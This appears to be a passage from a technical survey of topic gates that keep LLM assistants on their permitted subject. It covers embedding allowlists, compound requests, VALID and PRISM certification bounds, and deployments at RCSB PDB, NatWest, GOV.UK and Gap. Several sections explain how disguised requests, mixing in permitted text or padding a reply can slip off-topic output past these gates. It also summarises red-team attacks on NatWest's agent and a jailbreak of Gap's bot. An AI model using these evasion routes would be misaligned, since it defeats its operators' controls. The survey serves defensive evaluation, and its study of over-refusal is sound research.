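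On Llama 3.1 8B, raising α from 0 to 2 increased refusals of disguised questions from 1% to 30% and of plain ones from 18% to 81%. Dong and colleagues' results show in-scope acceptance falling in all five models, and from 99% to 44% in this one, although they describe it as stable or better. The method also needs access to the model's scores for every token under both prompts.

Retraining worked less well. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of in-scope and out-of-scope questions for ten assistants. Gemma 3 27B then refused 35% of disguised questions, up from 18%, but only 54% of undisguised ones, down from 94%. Qwen-3 4B nearly stopped refusing. NVIDIA's training on dialogues with distractors had worked far better, so the problem is probably this particular training recipe.

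A company could also have a small model restate each message and pass only the restatement to a separate gate. An embedding allowlist would then compare its examples with a bare virology question instead of a story about banking, and the similarity should fall. Lei and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It could fail if the restating model keeps the cover story or cuts a detail that shows a legitimate request is in scope. For example, the model might reduce the bereaved customer's message to the bank to "What documents do you need?", which omits the reason for asking.

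## Compound requests: permitted and unpermitted parts together

A *compound request* openly combines in-scope and out-of-scope requests in one message or conversation, unlike a disguised request, which hides an out-of-scope question behind a permitted subject. A customer of the online shop might type, "Where is my parcel? And can you help my son with his fractions homework?" The shop wants to answer the first question and decline the second, but most gates return one verdict for the whole message. Admitting the message also sends the homework question to the general model, while refusing it leaves the customer's parcel question unanswered.

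Estimates of how often people ask for several things at once vary widely. *BlendX* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 52% of the messages in an internal Amazon dialogue dataset contained more than one intent. In *MIntRec2.0* (2024), annotators looked for additional intents in 3,230 test utterances and found a second one in only 4.2%. Neither figure measures how often one of the requests is out of scope, which is probably much rarer.

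### What mixing does to a similarity score

A similarity gate computes one embedding for the whole message. As a simplified model, suppose that the parcel question and the homework question have embeddings p and h, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Let w be the weight of the homework relative to the parcel question. The message's embedding is then

m = (p + w × h) / √(1 + w²),

where the division brings its length back to 1. If the homework has no similarity to any permitted example and the parcel question alone scores s, the message scores

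s / √(1 + w²).

The delivery question in AISIX's sample allowlist scored 0.574. If a request mixes it equally with the homework, w is 1 and the score falls to 0.574 / √2, or about 0.41. That is still above the threshold of 0.3, so the gate admits both parts. If the homework has three times the weight, the score falls to 0.574 / √10, or about 0.18, and the gate refuses both. Refusals start when w reaches about 1.6.

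The order-status question in the same list has a much smaller margin, since it scored only 0.309 by itself. Mixing it equally with a homework request would lower the score to 0.22, and a homework request with a quarter of the question's weight would be enough to trigger a refusal. Whether the customer gets an answer therefore depends on how closely the permitted part resembles a stored example and how much else the customer wrote.

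Mixing also weakens a blocklist. A forbidden request that scores 0.60 alone would score 0.42 when mixed equally with an unrelated question, below the 0.47 threshold API7 used for the same embedding model.

Embedding a combined text often gives a result similar to adding the embeddings of its parts, although real models don't compute it that way. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that when a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, it moves further from them as the sentences become more varied. For two sentences whose embeddings are at right angles, their formula gives a similarity of 0.707 between the whole text and each sentence, which is the 1/√2 in the calculation above. They also joined ten sentences from scientific papers, computed one embedding for the combined text, and compared it with the embeddings of the separate sentences.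 Across 600 such texts, the more varied the sentences were, the further they tended to be from the whole, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that a weighted sum of sentence embeddings accounted for about 88% of the variation in a document's embedding, on average. Sentences near the beginning usually had larger weights. In models that mark word positions in the most common way, adding irrelevant text equal to 20% of a document lowered its similarity to the original to 0.885 when the text was added at the start, but only to 0.963 when it was added at the end. The study tested documents rather than chat messages, but the shop's gate might similarly admit a message with the parcel question before the homework and refuse it with the order reversed.

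Length alone can change similarity scores. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between them. The average rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150 words with one BGE model, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with all-mpnet-base-v2. With some models, a long homework question might therefore raise the message's similarity to everything, including the permitted examples, and partly cancel the dilution. A shop needs to test compound messages on its own embedding model, with the parts in both orders and at several lengths.

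### One label for two requests

In NeMo's dialog flows, a language model gives the customer's message a label, called a canonical form, and the matching flow sets the next step. If the model writes "ask about delivery", the flow moves to "answer delivery question", and the label leaves out the homework request. If the next step is to look up the order and send a fixed reply, the homework request goes unanswered, which suits the shop fairly well. If the general model writes the reply, it receives the full message and may also help with the fractions.

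If the label is instead "ask for homework help", a flow for off-topic requests sends a refusal and the parcel question goes unanswered. The model could also generate a label covering both requests, but no flow would match it unless the developer had foreseen that combination.

Older chatbots have the same limitation. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the detected intent determines the response. CLINC150 and Banking77, two datasets that researchers use to train and test intent detectors, encourage this by giving each message a single label.

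*Multi-intent detection* drops that assumption and returns every intent in a message. Yoon and colleagues tested how well it works when requests aren't simply joined with "and". Earlier datasets had combined single requests using "and", "and then", "and also" or a comma. Their BlendX dataset also uses other connecting words or none at all, turns one request into an "-ing" phrase, and replaces repeated words with pronouns. For example, "play my playlist" and "add another song to my playlist" can become "play my playlist and add another song to it".

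They tested two trained detectors. TFMN predicts how many intents a message contains and then picks that many of the likeliest ones. SLIM makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each intent. Messages contained one, two or three intents. The accuracy on combinations of Banking77 requests was:

| Training and test messages | TFMN | SLIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on simple joins | 77% | 84% |
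| Trained on simple joins, tested on BlendX | 37% | 70% |
| Trained and tested on BlendX | 64% | 75% |

TFMN's accuracy halved when the wording became more varied. It scored 62% on the BlendX messages joined in the old way but only 8% on those combined by more varied rules, so it had probably learned to count the joining words. SLIM lost less accuracy, possibly because it doesn't have to predict the number of intents first. Training on varied messages helped both models.

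Even 75% is low for a gate, but the task is harder than the shop's. The detector has to identify up to three of 77 banking intents, while the shop only needs to know which parts of a message are in scope. Yoon and colleagues also left out CLINC150's out-of-scope messages, so their combinations contain only recognized intents. A detector could do well on BlendX and still miss the homework request because it has no label for homework.

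### A trained classifier has to pick a side

GovTech's classifier gives one probability that a message is off topic for the system prompt. When a message asks about both the parcel and the homework, "on topic" and "off topic" are each only half right. The classifier's answer depends on how its training data labelled such messages, and if the developer never considered how to label them, that answer is left to chance.

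Pal and colleagues tested Uber's gate, which uses a language model and a written allowlist, on messages that joined a valid request to an out-of-scope or adversarial one. The gate blocked 92.2% of them. Whether those blocks count as errors depends on how the messages are labeled. If the gate should block them, its overall false-refusal rate is 3.6% and its accuracy is 95.6%. If it should let them through because they contain a legitimate request, the same decisions give a false-refusal rate of 17.1% and an accuracy of 88.6%.

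Blocking makes sense for an agent that can take actions, because the second request might be an attempt to misuse its tools. It suits the shop less. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 messages were compound, a gate as strict as Uber's would turn away about 92 customers with a legitimate question. GovTech's cross-encoder would make almost the same number of false refusals, 95, among 9,500 ordinary on-topic messages.

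### When the parts arrive in different messages

The customer might ask about the parcel first and bring up the homework several messages later. A gate that screens the whole conversation as one text will probably miss the homework. In the simplified model, a conversation with nine identically embedded parcel messages and one homework message of equal weight scores 0.574 × 9 / √82, or about 0.570. The homework lowers the score by only about 0.004. A blocklist has the same problem, because a forbidden message that scores 0.60 alone would add only about 0.07 to the conversation's score. API7 therefore screens each message separately.

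A gate that screens each message separately lacks the context it needs to understand a follow-up such as "and the second one?" In *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding*, Ahmad, Kowol and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to find all the intents in customers' messages about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Adding the system's previous message raised the classifier's overall F1 from 0.89 to 0.92. Its F1 on requests for restaurant information, which customers often shorten, rose from 0.58 to 0.86.

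A cap on the number of screened messages creates another gap. By default, AISIX screens only the eight newest user messages. This matters little in an ordinary chat, because the gate screened the older messages when they arrived. But an application can submit a long existing conversation to the gateway for the first time, and a homework question ten messages back then reaches the general model unscreened. A last message such as "please deal with my first question too" might be enough to get it answered. API7 advises setting the cap to cover the longest history that the company needs to screen. It also offers a setting that screens only what the model has not yet answered, which keeps an old aside from blocking later questions but leaves earlier history unchecked.

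General models are also more likely to follow a change of subject later in a conversation. Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 conversations. Between the first turn and the ninth, the share of distractors that Mixtral-Instruct engaged with rose from 26% to 52%. GPT-4 Turbo's share rose from 14% to 19%, and that of NVIDIA's specially trained model from 0% to 2%. The models are old, but the result suggests that a gate may be needed most late in a conversation, when a score for the whole conversation is least sensitive.

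To keep earlier context distinct, Amazon researchers Pi, Bagavan and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Shoot The Breeze*, compare each new sentence with overlapping chunks of four earlier sentences. A language model estimates the probability that the new sentence follows sensibly from each chunk. If one chunk fits well, the gate relies mainly on that chunk, so a customer can return to something from much earlier. If none does, it relies mainly on the average over all chunks. The best match gets about 90% of the weight when its probability is 0.9, but only 2% when its probability is 0.1. The gate also makes a smaller adjustment for how typical the sentence is of the product's usual conversations.

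They tested the method on simulated conversations about video streaming, with equal numbers of replies to earlier points and topic changes. When a reply came more than 512 tokens after the point it answered, the method was right 78% of the time, against 64% for a model that read the history as one text and had to cut it off. With gaps of up to 300 tokens, the two performed about equally. The method recognized 98% of the replies but, judging by its precision, also mistook about 41% of the topic changes for replies.

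A topic gate would need more than this, because a sentence can follow from the conversation and still be out of scope. Pi and colleagues assume that everything before the new sentence was on topic. If the assistant has already helped with one out-of-scope fractions problem, "what about question two?" follows naturally.

Another option is to rewrite each follow-up as a complete question before screening it. The assistant in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) turns "and yesterday?" into the full question it refers to, and asks the user for any necessary detail that is missing. The shop's gate could then judge "Where is my second parcel?" or "How do I solve the second fractions problem?" by its wording alone. Rewriting normally takes a call to a language model, and a rewriter that mistakes what the follow-up refers to can turn a legitimate question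 into an off-topic one.

### Splitting, answering part, or checking the reply

The easiest remedy is a better refusal message. The shop could keep a gate that accepts or rejects each message as a whole, and answer rejected messages with "I can only help with orders and returns. If you have a question about an order, please send it by itself." This needs no new software, but customers have to type the parcel question again, and some won't bother. It also doesn't help with compound messages that the gate admits.

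Splitting the message deals with both errors. A language model separates it into individual requests, and the gate checks each one. In the simplified model, the parcel question's score returns to 0.574 and the homework's to 0. The extra checks can add little overhead, since AISIX already sends several texts to the embedding model in one batch, but splitting adds a model call and a delay to every message, including the great majority that contain only one request.

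The splitter has to divide the message by request, not by sentence. "It's my daughter's birthday on Friday. Will her present arrive in time?" contains one request, but a strict allowlist would refuse the first sentence on its own. The parts may also depend on each other. Yoon and colleagues doubt that people's messages can always be separated completely, and in "play my playlist and add another song to it" the second part makes no sense alone until "it" is replaced with "my playlist". Splitting doesn't help with "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel", which is a single out-of-scope request about an in-scope subject.

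More parts also mean more chances for a mistake. If the gate wrongly refuses 5% of in-scope requests and its errors are independent, a customer with two in-scope questions has a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of losing at least one answer. The harm is smaller than before because the other question usually still gets answered.

Splitting can improve the answers too. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who asked for returns, changes to a pending order, a new address and tracking information in one dialogue. An agent that treated the requests as one job mixed up details from different orders and reported that everything was done. Another version, which checked each change separately before making it, succeeded. This is a single case in which every request was in scope, but a shop that splits messages for this reason could also pass the parts to its topic gate.

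After splitting, the shop can answer only the permitted part. The safest way is to send the general model only the parcel question, so that it can't solve the fractions, and add a fixed sentence declining the rest. A simpler version sends the full message with an instruction to answer only questions about orders, but like a system prompt, this relies on the general model to follow the instruction. A gate can also return a set of labels without splitting the message. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) does this for business questions that need several data sources, with a fallback for irrelevant questions. The shop would need a "something else" label alongside its permitted topics, and compound messages to test the gate on.

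Checking the reply catches homework help that got past the input gate, however the customer phrased the request. But AISIX screens the reply as a single text, so an answer that is half about the parcel and half about fractions could get through for the same reason the message did. If the check refuses the reply, the customer loses the parcel answer too. AISIX also holds back the whole reply until the check has finished, which delays text the customer would otherwise see word by word. The shop could check each sentence and remove only the off-topic ones, though a sentence such as "Then multiply both by three" is hard to judge alone. VALID, the subject of the next section, also checks replies, but with a proven bound on what it lets through.

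## VALID: checking the reply against a narrow model

A gate can also check a reply by measuring how likely a model trained only on the permitted subject would be to write it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a gate of this kind adapted from a 2023 method for limiting how much copyrighted text a model reproduces.

VALID uses two language models. The general model writes the reply. A much smaller *guide model*, trained only on text from the permitted domain, then computes the probability of that reply. If the reply is far more probable under the general model than under the guide model, it is probably off topic.

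The guide receives the reply but not the user's prompt. A disguised request may get a bank's general model to write about viruses, but the disguise can't change the guide's score for that text.

### The algorithm

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these. For a prompt x and a reply y of N tokens, write L(y|x) for the reply's probability under the general model and G(y) for its probability under the guide. The developer chooses a limit k and a maximum number of attempts T. VALID then works as follows:

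1. The general model generates a reply y.
2. The gate computes log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)).
3. If the result is at most kN, the user gets the reply.
4. Otherwise, the gate discards the reply and the general model tries again. After T discarded replies, the system abstains.

The limit grows with N because the log ratio does. If each token is twice as probable under the general model as under the guide, the log ratio is 10 for ten tokens and 100 for a hundred, even though the longer text is no further off topic. So k limits the average log ratio per token. With k = 2, tokens can on average be up to four (2²) times as probable under the general model as under the guide.

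### The bound

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system, gate included, sends the reply y to the prompt x. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The proof starts with a single attempt. The system sends y only if the general model proposes it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and the gate accepts it. If the gate accepts y, the rule in step 3 rearranges to L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of sending y on that attempt is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). If the gate rejects y, the chance is zero. Summing over T attempts multiplies this bound by T. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound also holds for prompts that an attacker has optimized.

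In this example, two replies have ten tokens each, with k = 2 and T = 1. The general model assigns every token a probability of 0.1. The guide assigns each token a probability of 0.05 in the on-topic reply and 0.01 in the off-topic one.

- For the on-topic reply, the log ratio is 10 × log₂ 2 = 10. The limit is 20, so the gate accepts it.
- For the off-topic reply, it is 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33, so the gate rejects it. The bound is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

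Suppose a user types "Repeat after me:" followed by the off-topic text. The general model then produces that text almost every time, which raises the log ratio to about 66, so the gate still rejects it. To get the text through, an attacker needs a prompt that makes the general model's probability of writing it about 10⁻¹⁴ or less. Emde and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. The attacker also can't normally see the guide's scores.

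The proof assumes that L(y|x) is the probability that the general model actually generates the reply. Many companies set a low temperature to get consistent answers, which pushes that probability towards 1. In the example, the on-topic reply would then have a log ratio of about 43 and also fail the check. A company therefore has to let the wording vary if it wants both the bound and usable answers. It also needs the general model's token probabilities, which a provider may not supply.

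### Plays, newsgroups and medical answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains:

| Permitted domain | General model | Parameters in the guide | Out-of-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, a language-inference dataset, an old Bible |
| Computing newsgroups | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 109 million | Other newsgroups and the texts above |
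| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

They first chose k so that the gate refused 10% of in-domain texts. In all three domains, the bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the out-of-domain texts. A bound this low is less strict than it sounds, because any particular ten-token reply has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if each token has a probability of 0.1.

Comparing the bound with the general model's probabilities is more informative. In the medical test, for 99% of the out-of-domain answers taken from a dataset, the bound was at least a million times lower than the answer's probability under the general model with an ordinary prompt. The median factor was about 10²⁴. When the general model wrote the answers, the median factor improved to about 10³³, but for a tenth of them the bound was at least 10⁸ times *higher* than the general model's probability.

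VALID also did well as an ordinary detector. With k = 5.35, it rejected 99% of the out-of-domain medical test answers and 1% of the in-domain ones.

Getting a low bound for every out-of-domain reply meant refusing more in-domain answers. Emde and colleagues call a system *domain-certified* at a level ε if no prompt can give a forbidden reply a probability above ε. The developer decides which replies to forbid and can choose not to forbid harmless nonsense. Nobody can list every forbidden reply, so Emde and colleagues estimate ε from the worst case in a test set. In the medical test, they reached ε = 10⁻⁵ by refusing 15% of in-domain answers.

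For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year, the paper recommends an ε of about 10⁻⁹. If ε were 10⁻⁵, an attacker who always used the best possible prompt could get a particular reply about once every 2.8 hours.

More attempts reduce false refusals. Allowing five instead of one roughly halved them for k above 2 and made the bound only five times looser. But the company also pays for every rejected reply. If the gate rejects each reply to an off-topic request with probability 0.99, the general model writes an average of

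(1 − 0.99⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 4.9

replies before the system answers or abstains. The chance of an off-topic reply getting through also rises, from 1% to about 4.9%.

The guide is safer than the general model but can't replace it. On an artificial task of sorting and transforming characters, the guide, a small model trained only on the permitted task, produced 60% to 67% valid sequences, while the general model produced 91% to 93%.

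### One reply or any reply

The bound applies to one exact wording at a time, but a shop that doesn't want its assistant to write limericks cares about the chance of getting any limerick. The sum of the bounds for all forbidden replies would be an upper limit on that chance, but there are far too many replies to list, and the sum could easily exceed 1.

Bounds on individual replies can imply very little about the total probability of an off-topic reply. As an extreme example, suppose that at each of ten positions the general model chooses among 25 equally likely tokens, all off topic, and that each has a probability of 0.01 under the guide. Every token is then four times as probable under the general model, which is just within the limit when k = 2. Each of the 25¹⁰ possible replies satisfies the bound, with a probability of 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. But all of them are off topic, so the system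 always sends an off-topic reply.

VALID did much better than this in the medical test, where it rejected 99% of the off-topic answers. But that figure was measured on a test set, like the catch rates of the other gates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it for new requests.

A low bound on a particular reply is also easy to get, because any output filter that rejects that reply regardless of the prompt has a bound of zero for it. Rejecting off-topic replies that nobody has tested is harder.

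Other methods do bound the total chance of sending an unsafe reply. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that combines several models, some of them safe, without needing to know which. It favours replies to which several models give similar probabilities, and abstains after R failed attempts. For any set of unsafe replies, the chance of sending one is at most R times the average chance among the safest models. R doesn't grow with the length of the reply, whereas VALID's factor of 2^(kN) reaches about 10³² for 20 tokens at k = 5.35.

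A company using consensus sampling as a topic gate would need several models that reliably stay on topic and often give similar probabilities to the same replies. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign models may overlap very little, in which case the system mostly abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the original method as neither robust nor practical enough to deploy, and so proposes a variant.

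Statistical guarantees can also limit an overall error rate, but only under assumptions about the traffic. The guarantee in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers missed attacks only if future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and it excludes attackers who adapt to the gate. Li and colleagues' bound on false refusals has a similar condition. VALID's bound needs no assumption about the requests, but it covers only single replies.

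### Short replies and padded ones

The bound fails for very short replies. With k = 5.35 and one attempt, the bound for a single token is about 41 times its probability under the guide. If the guide gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.05, the bound is about 2, which restricts nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. A model can answer most of the disguised exam questions in OffTopicEval with one letter.

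Short replies can also be ambiguous. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often to file a return. The same reply to "How often should I shower?" is off topic, but the guide gives it the same score. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the guide receives the word "shower".

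VALID's medical test excluded ambiguous answers, such as "10 million people every year", and answers of fewer than ten tokens, on the grounds that modern models tend to be wordy. A later study that applied similar filters to the same question set kept only 5,800 of 98,200 answers. The published bounds therefore don't show how VALID would handle an assistant that gives brief answers.

The bound tightens as replies get longer only if the average token's probability under the guide is below 2^(−k), or about 0.024 at k = 5.35. For a 20-token reply, the bound is about 10⁻⁸ if the tokens average 0.01, but it exceeds 1 if they average 0.03.

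Because the check averages over tokens, a compound request can also get off-topic text accepted. In the worked example, an on-topic token adds 1 to the log ratio, an off-topic token adds about 3.3, and every token raises the limit by 2. A 30-token limerick fails by itself, with a log ratio of about 100 against a limit of 60. But if the assistant first writes 40 tokens about a parcel, the whole reply has a log ratio just under 140 and a limit of 140, so the check accepts the reply, including the limerick.

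Emde and colleagues consider a related attack, in which the user has the general model copy out text that the guide rates as highly probable before giving bomb-making instructions. They expect it to fail because the guide was never trained on such instructions and should give them very low probabilities. That may be right for bombs, but enough padding could still offset the low probability of a mildly off-topic passage. A shop could check each sentence separately, but the bound is weakest for short texts.

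### Unfamiliar answers and medical disguises

A guide trained on a narrow collection may also give low probabilities to correct answers in an unfamiliar style. Emde and colleagues measured this with two sets of medical questions. They counted a question as correct only if the general model chose the right option and the gate accepted a reference answer. On PubMedQA, which also supplied the guide's training data, the score fell from 73.4% without a gate to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

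On medical questions from the MMLU exam collection, the score was only 37.1% at ε = 1, a level that guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The guide assigned many of the exam answers probabilities closer to those of off-topic text. Training the guide on similar questions would probably help, but a shop can't collect examples of every style of correct answer its assistant might give a customer.

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the released medical guide on 100 maths problems that a language model had written as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. At the best threshold for this test, VALID caught 86% of them but refused 17% of legitimate medical answers. On plain maths questions, the figures were 94% and 6%. No bound below 1 was possible on the disguised problems unless the gate refused at least 30% of legitimate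 answers. Labelling these problems off-topic is debatable, since a hospital might well want its assistant to calculate a dose, but the drop in performance shows that permitted language can make off-topic content harder to detect even when the gate ignores the prompt.

Emde and colleagues also reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and generated convincing explanations for the false versions. VALID distinguished these from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80. This tests truth more than topic, and they had already said that a small guide might fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

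### Guides that start from a pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues trace many of these problems to training the guide from scratch. Their method, PRISM, instead starts with Llama 3.2 1B, which is already trained on general text. Without further training, Llama is a very poor guide because it also gives high probabilities to ordinary off-topic text. On real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, its AUROC was 0.19, far worse than chance (0.5).

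They therefore trained it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. One version, PRISM-GA, learns to raise the probability of the medical answers and lower that of the others. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the probability with a classifier's score. Here are the PubMedQA scores at two levels of ε:

| Guide | No gate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
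| VALID, retested | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two VALID rows use the same training method and a guide that the original team released, but their scores differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but they used a wider range of off-topic texts. Since ε depends on the worst text in the test set, adding one difficult text can force a much stricter threshold. A company could therefore get very different results from certifying the same assistant on two different collections.

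On the LMSYS conversations, VALID had an AUROC of 0.97, so it still ranked most replies correctly. But to reach any bound below 1, it had to refuse more than half of the legitimate medical answers. Both PRISM versions reached such bounds with a false refusal rate below 20%, and PRISM-BC's was below 5%. PRISM-BC also caught all the disguised maths problems without refusing any legitimate answers.

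The proof doesn't require G(y) to be a probability, so PRISM-BC can use a classifier's score instead. But a classifier can give a text an extremely low score, and the resulting tiny bound means little more than that the classifier rejects the text. The low false-refusal rates are better evidence that PRISM-BC is a good gate. Unlike VALID, both versions need off-topic examples for training. Neither guide receives the prompt, so "Once a year" remains a problem.

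*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while the general model is still writing. At each token, the method blends the general model's probabilities with those of a trusted model, and it limits how far the blend can move from the trusted model's probabilities over the whole reply. With one pair of models, this took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation. The method was built to prevent copying of copyrighted books. The paper suggests that it could work with any trusted model but does not test whether it keeps replies on topic. A shop could try it with a model trained on orders and returns. However, the trusted model also receives the prompt in this design, so a disguised request could influence both models.

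## Topic gates in working services and agent systems

Nearly all the error rates so far come from stored test sets. Organisations that put a gate in front of real users tend to describe its design but not how often it is wrong. The figures they do publish are their own, and outsiders can't check them against the conversations.

### A help desk for protein researchers

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of more than 245,000 three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Researchers who deposit a structure often need help with file formats or validation reports, and the archive's US branch, RCSB PDB, received about 19,000 messages from them in 2025. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses the archive's documentation to answer routine questions. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and anyone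 can use it without an account.

Before the assistant retrieves any documents, a short call to the model labels the message on-topic or off-topic. The gate accepts questions about depositing structures, validation reports, how staff check submissions, the archive's policies, data formats and structural biology methods. It also accepts greetings, which avoids the trouble AISIX has with "ok, thanks". It rejects sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam.

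The model also rewrites follow-ups as complete questions before retrieval, using up to three earlier turns. The paper doesn't specify whether the gate checks the original message or the rewritten one. If it checks the original, a follow-up such as "and for the second file?" contains very little information about the topic.

The gate's scope is wider than the documentation, which has only 183 passages. A question about a laboratory technique can pass the gate as a structural biology method even if no passage answers it. As a second check, the system prompt instructs the model to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient and to direct the user to a feedback form that reaches the support team. The model may not follow this instruction, as with any system prompt, but this check lets the gate be lenient. The gate has to stop only plainly irrelevant messages, and a researcher with an unusual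 question can reach a person instead of being refused.

Chithari and colleagues don't report the gate's error rate or how many messages the assistant has handled. The 19,000 messages are the workload of the existing help desk. They report that the assistant handled common questions effectively in an internal evaluation, but give no figures. Users can rate answers, and the team exports the ratings every week, but a researcher whom the gate has wrongly refused may write to the staff instead of rating the answer.

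### A bank's triage agent

The British bank NatWest has built an agent that questions customers who report a suspicious payment, then classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive so that the right team can take over. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of protection on the customer's messages. Amazon Bedrock filters harmful and manipulative content, and NatWest's own controls block unauthorised product requests, questions that probe the bank's internal processes, and messages in languages other than English. The paper doesn't mention Bedrock's denied topics, which are short written definitions of subjects to refuse, so most of the topic gating appears to come from NatWest's own controls.

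The control on product requests is hard to get right because a scam report can share its subject and most of its vocabulary with a product request. A customer who writes "I put £5,000 into a bond that turned out to be fake" is reporting a scam, which the agent exists to help with. A customer who writes "Which of your bonds should I put £5,000 into?" is asking for a product.

The team used thousands of attack prompts and harmless examples for the input controls, and customer messages paired with good and bad responses for the output checks. The input controls detected hate speech and prompt injection (text meant to override the model's instructions) with over 98% accuracy, and the output checks detected invented content with over 95%. The results include no separate figure for product requests and no false-refusal rate.

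Accuracy alone doesn't show the false-refusal rate, because it also depends on what share of the test messages are attacks. If nine in ten were attacks, a filter could catch every attack, wrongly refuse 19% of the harmless messages and still be 98.1% accurate. Atreya and colleagues don't report this share.

Testers then attacked the agent through a realistic web interface. They inserted fake chat histories, manipulated code, wrote in other languages and tried to extract the agent's internal reasoning. The team rewrote the guardrail prompts, changed how the system handled input, and replayed the original attacks automatically. The revised agent rejected the fabricated histories, kept to English and did not disclose its reasoning strategies. It also allowed relevant accusations, which fraud victims need to make, and harmless mentions of protected characteristics. This suggests that some of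 the changes were meant to reduce false refusals. The fixes worked against the original attacks, but new attacks may still succeed.

A separate component transfers some customers to a person, such as those who seem vulnerable, with precision and recall both above 90%. The paper doesn't explain whether customers who write in another language get the same treatment. That matters more than the hate-speech filter's accuracy to someone who has just lost their savings and writes in Polish.

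Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed, but their results come from tests. Language models simulated customers in about 3,000 cases based on call transcripts, and the bank's own experts tested the agent by hand. Neither test measures how often the controls turn away real customers.

### In-scope questions that get no answer

The UK government comes closer to publishing that number for its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. The assistant uses only official guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. Filters and rules help determine which questions it answers (Government Digital Service, 2024). *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that users asked about 26,500 questions in two public pilots, and that the assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

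The other 12% aren't all mistakes by a gate. In the first pilot, the assistant couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how people worded them, so the team let it ask for clarification. But to a citizen who gets no answer about a visa, it probably doesn't matter which component failed. GovTech's classifier wrongly refused about 1% of on-topic prompts in its synthetic test. The two figures measure different things, and the 12% includes failures elsewhere in the system.

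The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant, about 1.9% of the questions, and Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. It doesn't explain how it counted the attempts. If the count came from the guardrails, it would leave out any attempt they failed to detect. The assistant that Government Digital Service (2026) released in its app in May 2026 has a published answer rate, but no published figure for how often it wrongly admits ordinary off-topic questions.

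Several layers of protection can together refuse many legitimate queries. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, estimates that its layers would wrongly refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries if each could refuse independently, and calls that unacceptable for a public service. If only about 30% of flagged queries ended in a refusal, the estimate would fall below 3%. Both figures are based largely on published literature. In one of its examples, a citizen asks about "controlled substances" in connection with healthcare benefits and triggers the topic boundary.

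Uber tries to find such cases before its gate starts blocking requests. A coding model drafts the allowlist from the agent's code, tools and prompts. Then, as Pal and colleagues describe, the gate runs on real traffic without blocking it, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. This should reduce the share of in-scope requests that match no permitted topic.

### Gap's misconfigured guardrails

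Gap's chatbot strayed off topic in December 2025 even though its supplier, Sierra, had safeguards. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* cites Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, who said a "bad actor" had been trying to jailbreak the agents of more than a dozen clients. According to her, Sierra's abuse detection intercepted every attempt except those on Gap's agent, whose guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the guardrails, and the chatbot stayed online.

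This explanation comes from the supplier, which didn't identify the guardrails or the faulty setting, so outsiders can't tell whether a topic gate was involved. If the explanation is right, the same product protected a dozen other companies that week. A supplier's test results apply only to customers whose settings match the tested ones. A shop could check its own settings by sending a few off-topic requests after every change.

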